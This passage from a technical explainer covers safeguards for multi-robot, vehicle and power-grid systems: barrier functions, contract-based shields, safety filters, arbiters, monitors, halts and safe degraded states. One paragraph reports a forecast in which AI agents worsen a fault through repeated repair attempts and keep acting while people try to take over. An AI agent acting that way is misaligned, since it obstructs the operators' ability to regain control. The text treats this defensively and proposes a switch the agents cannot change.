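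*A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou, 2026) describes a safeguard for robots in warehouse corridors that cross. A safety rule allows only one robot at a time in an area around the crossing, and the size of that area depends on the robots' stopping distances. A central controller also has a table showing which robot in each pair is preferred to yield. It uses the table to slow one robot before the safety rule has to intervene, but doesn't fix the order of crossing in advance.

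Rostomyan and colleagues prove that the robots can't all stop before the crossing with none told to move, provided the preferences and the robots' normal controllers meet certain conditions. The proof covers any number of robots, but the researchers have tested the method only in simulation. The robots in their model can't reverse, so the method wouldn't help two already face to face in one aisle.

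### Promises between shields

Shields that work separately can also forbid too much. Suppose two robots can each enter an aisle or wait, and the aisle has room for only one. The situation is unsafe only if both enter. But if each robot's shield has to guarantee safety whatever the other robot does, neither shield will ever let its robot enter, so both robots wait forever.

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) solves this by letting each agent's shield rely on guarantees from the others. If the second robot's shield guarantees that the second robot will wait, the first robot's shield can let the first robot enter. The guarantees may depend on each other, which is what made the safety cases for the battery and the depot circular. The method avoids this problem by checking all the guarantees together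 before using any of them, and the check has to show that no permitted combination of actions can break a guarantee. An earlier method, in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024), avoids circularity by ordering the agents so that each relies only on the guarantees of those before it.

The researchers tested the shields on six simulated tasks, including a warehouse and a line of cars. In one task, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third crosses. The third agent can cross only if the others make promises, because its shield must otherwise keep it out of the doorways in case they step off. For the safety rules chosen in three of the six tasks, including the warehouse, no set of fully separate shields could work. Where separate shields were possible, the agents earned more reward with promises. However, suitable promises have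 to be searched for. In the largest cases, the researchers examined up to 12,001 combinations and could certify at most 390.

### Experiments with groups of vehicles and robots

Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026) ran the most detailed recent test, described in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*. They simulated 16 cars on a roundabout and 12 at an intersection, all driven by learned policies chosen for being unsafe. Before each action, their filter predicts whether every car could still brake to a stop along its route without hitting anything. If not, it changes the action as little as possible. The table compares this filter with others over 60 runs of one simulated minute each. Collisions include those with the edge of the lane, and the third column counts runs that reached a state from which braking might not have prevented a collision.

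| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs that lost the guarantee | Switches to backup braking per 1,000 decisions | Cars reaching their goal per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 | | 0.87 |
| Best filter that checks only the next step | 0.25 | 60 | | 1.12 |
| Equal split between each pair of cars | 0 | 4 | 4.7 | 1.21 |
| Backup braking after any failed check | 0 | 0 | 65.7 | 1.18 |
| One central filter for all cars | 0 | 0 | 7.4 | 1.21 |
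| New filter in each car | 0 | 0 | 3.3 | 1.20 |

Preventing collisions didn't reduce the flow of traffic here, because cars that crash don't reach their goals. Filters that checked only the next step failed because they detected danger too late for the brakes to prevent a collision. The equal split caused no collisions, but it lost its guarantee in four runs. Two equal shares stay within the total allowance when robots move in a straight line, but cars also steer, and their combined movements during one time step can exceed it. The new filter divides the allowance along a line between the two cars, which both cars calculate from the same data.

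Xu and colleagues had already proved that their filter prevents collisions if the cars behave as modelled, cooperate, and exchange data without delay. The simulation met all three conditions, so the absence of collisions was expected. A lost message or a human driver would violate these conditions. The comparison between filters is more informative, since every filter faced the same unsafe policies.

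They also replaced 1,264 recorded human drivers on a real roundabout with simulated cars using the filter. The median journey fell from 12.0 to 10.3 seconds, and there were again no collisions. But the filter ignores right of way and lets a car enter whenever it can prove that the others have room to brake. In one case, a car already on the roundabout had to slow from 8.8 to about 3 m/s. Human drivers might not react as expected to a car that entered this way.

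Training with the filter switched on made the policies safer even after Xu and colleagues switched it off. Collisions fell from 0.89 to 0.04 per kilometre. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) trains agents with a filter specifically so that they can operate without one. That would save computation, but it relies on the agents having learned to act safely in every situation. In another test by Xu and colleagues, the safest policies running without a filter had 0.05 collisions per kilometre on the map they had trained on and 0.59 on a new one.

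Robots are harder to protect in a crowd, because one robot may have to move away from several others at once, and sometimes no available movement satisfies every rule. Sah and Keshavan (2026), in *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters*, simulated 6 to 12 robots crossing a square 5.2 metres wide. When the robots shared responsibility for avoiding collisions equally, at least one had no movement that satisfied every rule in about half of all time steps. Recalculating the shares at every step, so that robots with room to spare took on more responsibility, reduced this to about 6%. For robots of differing power, the number of runs in which some came too close fell from 118 to 24 out of 160.

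The safeguard still failed in 15% of the runs, even though these robots followed a simple fixed rule rather than a learned policy. The improved version also needs a central computer to calculate the shares, and it doesn't prevent deadlock.

Shields can fail with a single robot too. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026), a robot running a learned policy near moving hazards still collided in 27.3% of attempts with a shield, compared with 65.6% without one. Task success was almost the same (61.4% with the shield and 62.9% without it).

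### Slowing, spreading and arbitrating

Barrier rules suit vehicles because distance is easy to measure. Other safeguards deal with shared resources, such as the feeder from the previous section. The feeder can carry 10 megawatts (MW), and its base load is 4 MW. Three AI systems can each add 3 MW, which would bring the total to 13 MW.

**Rate limits** slow down changes that would otherwise happen too fast for anyone to respond. If each system may increase its demand by only 0.1 MW a minute, the three take 20 minutes to reach the feeder's limit, which gives the network company time to intervene. If nobody does, the overload still happens. Rate limits can also slow a response when speed is useful. A battery that must also reduce its demand slowly can't help much in an emergency, and in a feedback loop the extra delay can make a stable group unstable.

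**Randomised delays** prevent systems from acting at the same moment. After the one-hour block on the town's water heaters, 3,000 heaters started together and drew 12 MW. If each waited a random time of up to three hours, only about 500 of them would be on at any moment, in addition to the usual 1,000. Demand would stay near 6 MW, but some households would wait three hours for hot water. Random delays wouldn't help the three systems on the feeder if each runs for most of the night, because their running times would still overlap. Such delays are also unsuitable for urgent actions such as braking.

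**A central arbiter** resolves conflicts over something that not all the systems can have. On the feeder, it could let any two systems draw 3 MW while the third waits. However, all three then depend on the arbiter, which may become too slow as the group grows. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the cars had to act every 100 milliseconds, and the central filter took longer than that once there were 20 cars. The filters in individual cars averaged 8 milliseconds or less, even with 50 cars.

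The systems also need a rule for what to do if the arbiter fails. Suppose each permission lasts 15 minutes, after which a system may draw at most 2 MW. When the arbiter fails, the depot and the battery may still have permission for 3 MW each. If the factory immediately draws its 2 MW, the load is 12 MW. The factory has to wait until both permissions have expired, which brings the load down to exactly 10 MW.

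### Watching the group and stopping it

**Group-level monitoring** looks for collective behaviour that no single system can detect. A substation meter can show rising total load or swinging voltage without access to anyone's software. Monitoring can also check whether the assumptions behind a proof still hold. If the proof for the feeder assumes a base load of no more than 4 MW, the network company should get a warning when the load reaches 4.1 MW. Al-Refai and colleagues found that researchers in power, robotics, computing and communications rarely combine formal verification with run-time monitoring in this way.

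The main drawback of the monitor is false alarms. If it checks once a minute and wrongly raises an alarm once in 1,000 checks, staff will get more than 500 false alarms a year. Requiring three bad readings in a row would remove most of those caused by random noise, but it would also delay a real warning by two minutes.

**Automatic halts** are for failures that grow faster than people can react. They can disconnect a load or block an agent that floods a queue with requests. They reduce output, and the sudden change can cause new problems. If a halt removed all three systems from the feeder at once, the load would fall by 9 MW and the voltage would jump, as it did when data centres disconnected in Virginia. Removing the systems one at a time would change the voltage less abruptly but take longer.

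**Manual fallback** lets people take over in situations the designers didn't expect. But it was too slow for the final stage of the Iberian blackout, and it works only if the site keeps enough staff who know how to run the equipment by hand.

AI agents may also make a manual takeover harder. Hochstein (2026), who writes about software failures, predicts in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* an incident in which agents try to repair a fault and make it worse. In this scenario, people step in only after several failed repairs, and they have to understand both the original fault and what the agents have done to it. They may also have to counteract agents that are still attempting repairs. This is a forecast, but it suggests that a manual takeover should start by withdrawing the agents' permission to act, using a switch that the agents can't change.

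### Safeguards can interact too

The most serious objection to adding safeguards is that they are also controllers, so they can overcorrect, conflict or fail together like the systems they protect. Safeguards in conventional automation have already caused such problems. Amazon's health checks removed working machines during its 2025 outage, and overvoltage protection in Spain disconnected plants that were holding the voltage down.

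Safeguards could easily make the load on the feeder swing up and down. Suppose each of the three systems has a safeguard that stops it when the load exceeds 10 MW and restarts it when there is room. At 13 MW, all three stop, and the load falls to 4 MW. Each safeguard then detects enough room to restart its system, so all three restart and the load returns to 13 MW. Each safeguard would pass a test on its own, because stopping one system is enough to bring the load down to 10 MW.

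The best response is to design and analyse the safeguards together. In this case, the battery could stop after 1 second of overload, the depot after 5 seconds and the factory after 10. Stopping the battery would end the overload, so the other two would keep running. A system should restart only when the load is below 7 MW, since it will add 3 MW. The restart delays must also differ, because two systems that restarted together at 6.9 MW would bring the load to 12.9 MW. The feeder's protection has to tolerate the overload for longer than 10 seconds, or it will cut everybody off before the last safeguard can act.

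This joint analysis is much easier than analysing the AI systems themselves because the safeguards follow short written rules. If each of the three systems is either running or stopped, there are only eight combinations to check. For larger groups, engineers could use a model checker. They also have to look for shared sensors and power supplies, because even well-coordinated safeguards will fail together if they all read the same broken meter.

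Someone needs the authority to set the delays, though. On the feeder, the network company could make them another condition of connection.

### When stopping is dangerous

Many safeguards end by shutting something down, but *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other physical AI systems, argues that no response is safe in every situation. Stopping immediately can be dangerous when a robot is balancing, carrying a load or in contact with a person. The survey recommends putting the system in whichever state carries the least risk for the task, for example by lowering a load before switching off.

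A safe stop may also be safe only for a while. During the Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, Waymo's driverless taxis got stuck in heavy traffic in San Francisco. According to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026), some idled until their batteries were empty and then blocked traffic for hours. A stopped car can move out of the way only while its battery has charge. After that, someone has to retrieve it.

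In a chemical plant, stopping the wrong part can be much worse. Suppose a tank holds 10 tonnes of liquid in which a reaction releases 200 kilowatts of heat, and a cooling system removes heat at the same rate. If a safeguard switches everything off, the reaction continues without cooling. With a typical heat capacity of 2 kilojoules per kilogram per degree, the liquid warms by 0.6 °C a minute. After about 17 minutes it is 10 °C hotter. Many reactions run roughly twice as fast after such a rise, so the next 10 °C takes much less time. The safe response is to stop adding raw material but keep the cooling and the stirrer running.

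The site's other safeguards can undermine that response. Suppose a separate AI system manages the plant's electricity, and its safeguard disconnects large loads when demand is too high. If that safeguard disconnects the cooling, the tank warms up. The tank's safeguard then starts the emergency cooling, which draws even more power, and the electrical safeguard disconnects something else.

The plant's owner can prevent this by defining a safe degraded state for the whole site. In that state, the raw material is off, the cooling and stirrer are on, and offices and packing lines have no power. Engineers would then check four things:

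- The site's power supply can support everything that stays on.
- Every step on the way to the degraded state is safe, including the order in which equipment stops.
- Each system can reach its part of the state without messages from the others.
- The state can last until staff arrive and make the plant safe.

The feeder needs a similar plan. The factory may need 1.5 MW to keep molten glass from setting in its furnaces, and the depot may need 0.5 MW to charge vans for the morning. The battery can stop completely. Adding the base load of 4 MW brings the total to 6 MW, well within the limit. But if the three systems are drawing 9 MW when the emergency begins, they have to shed 7 MW, and they should do so in steps small enough to keep the voltage steady.
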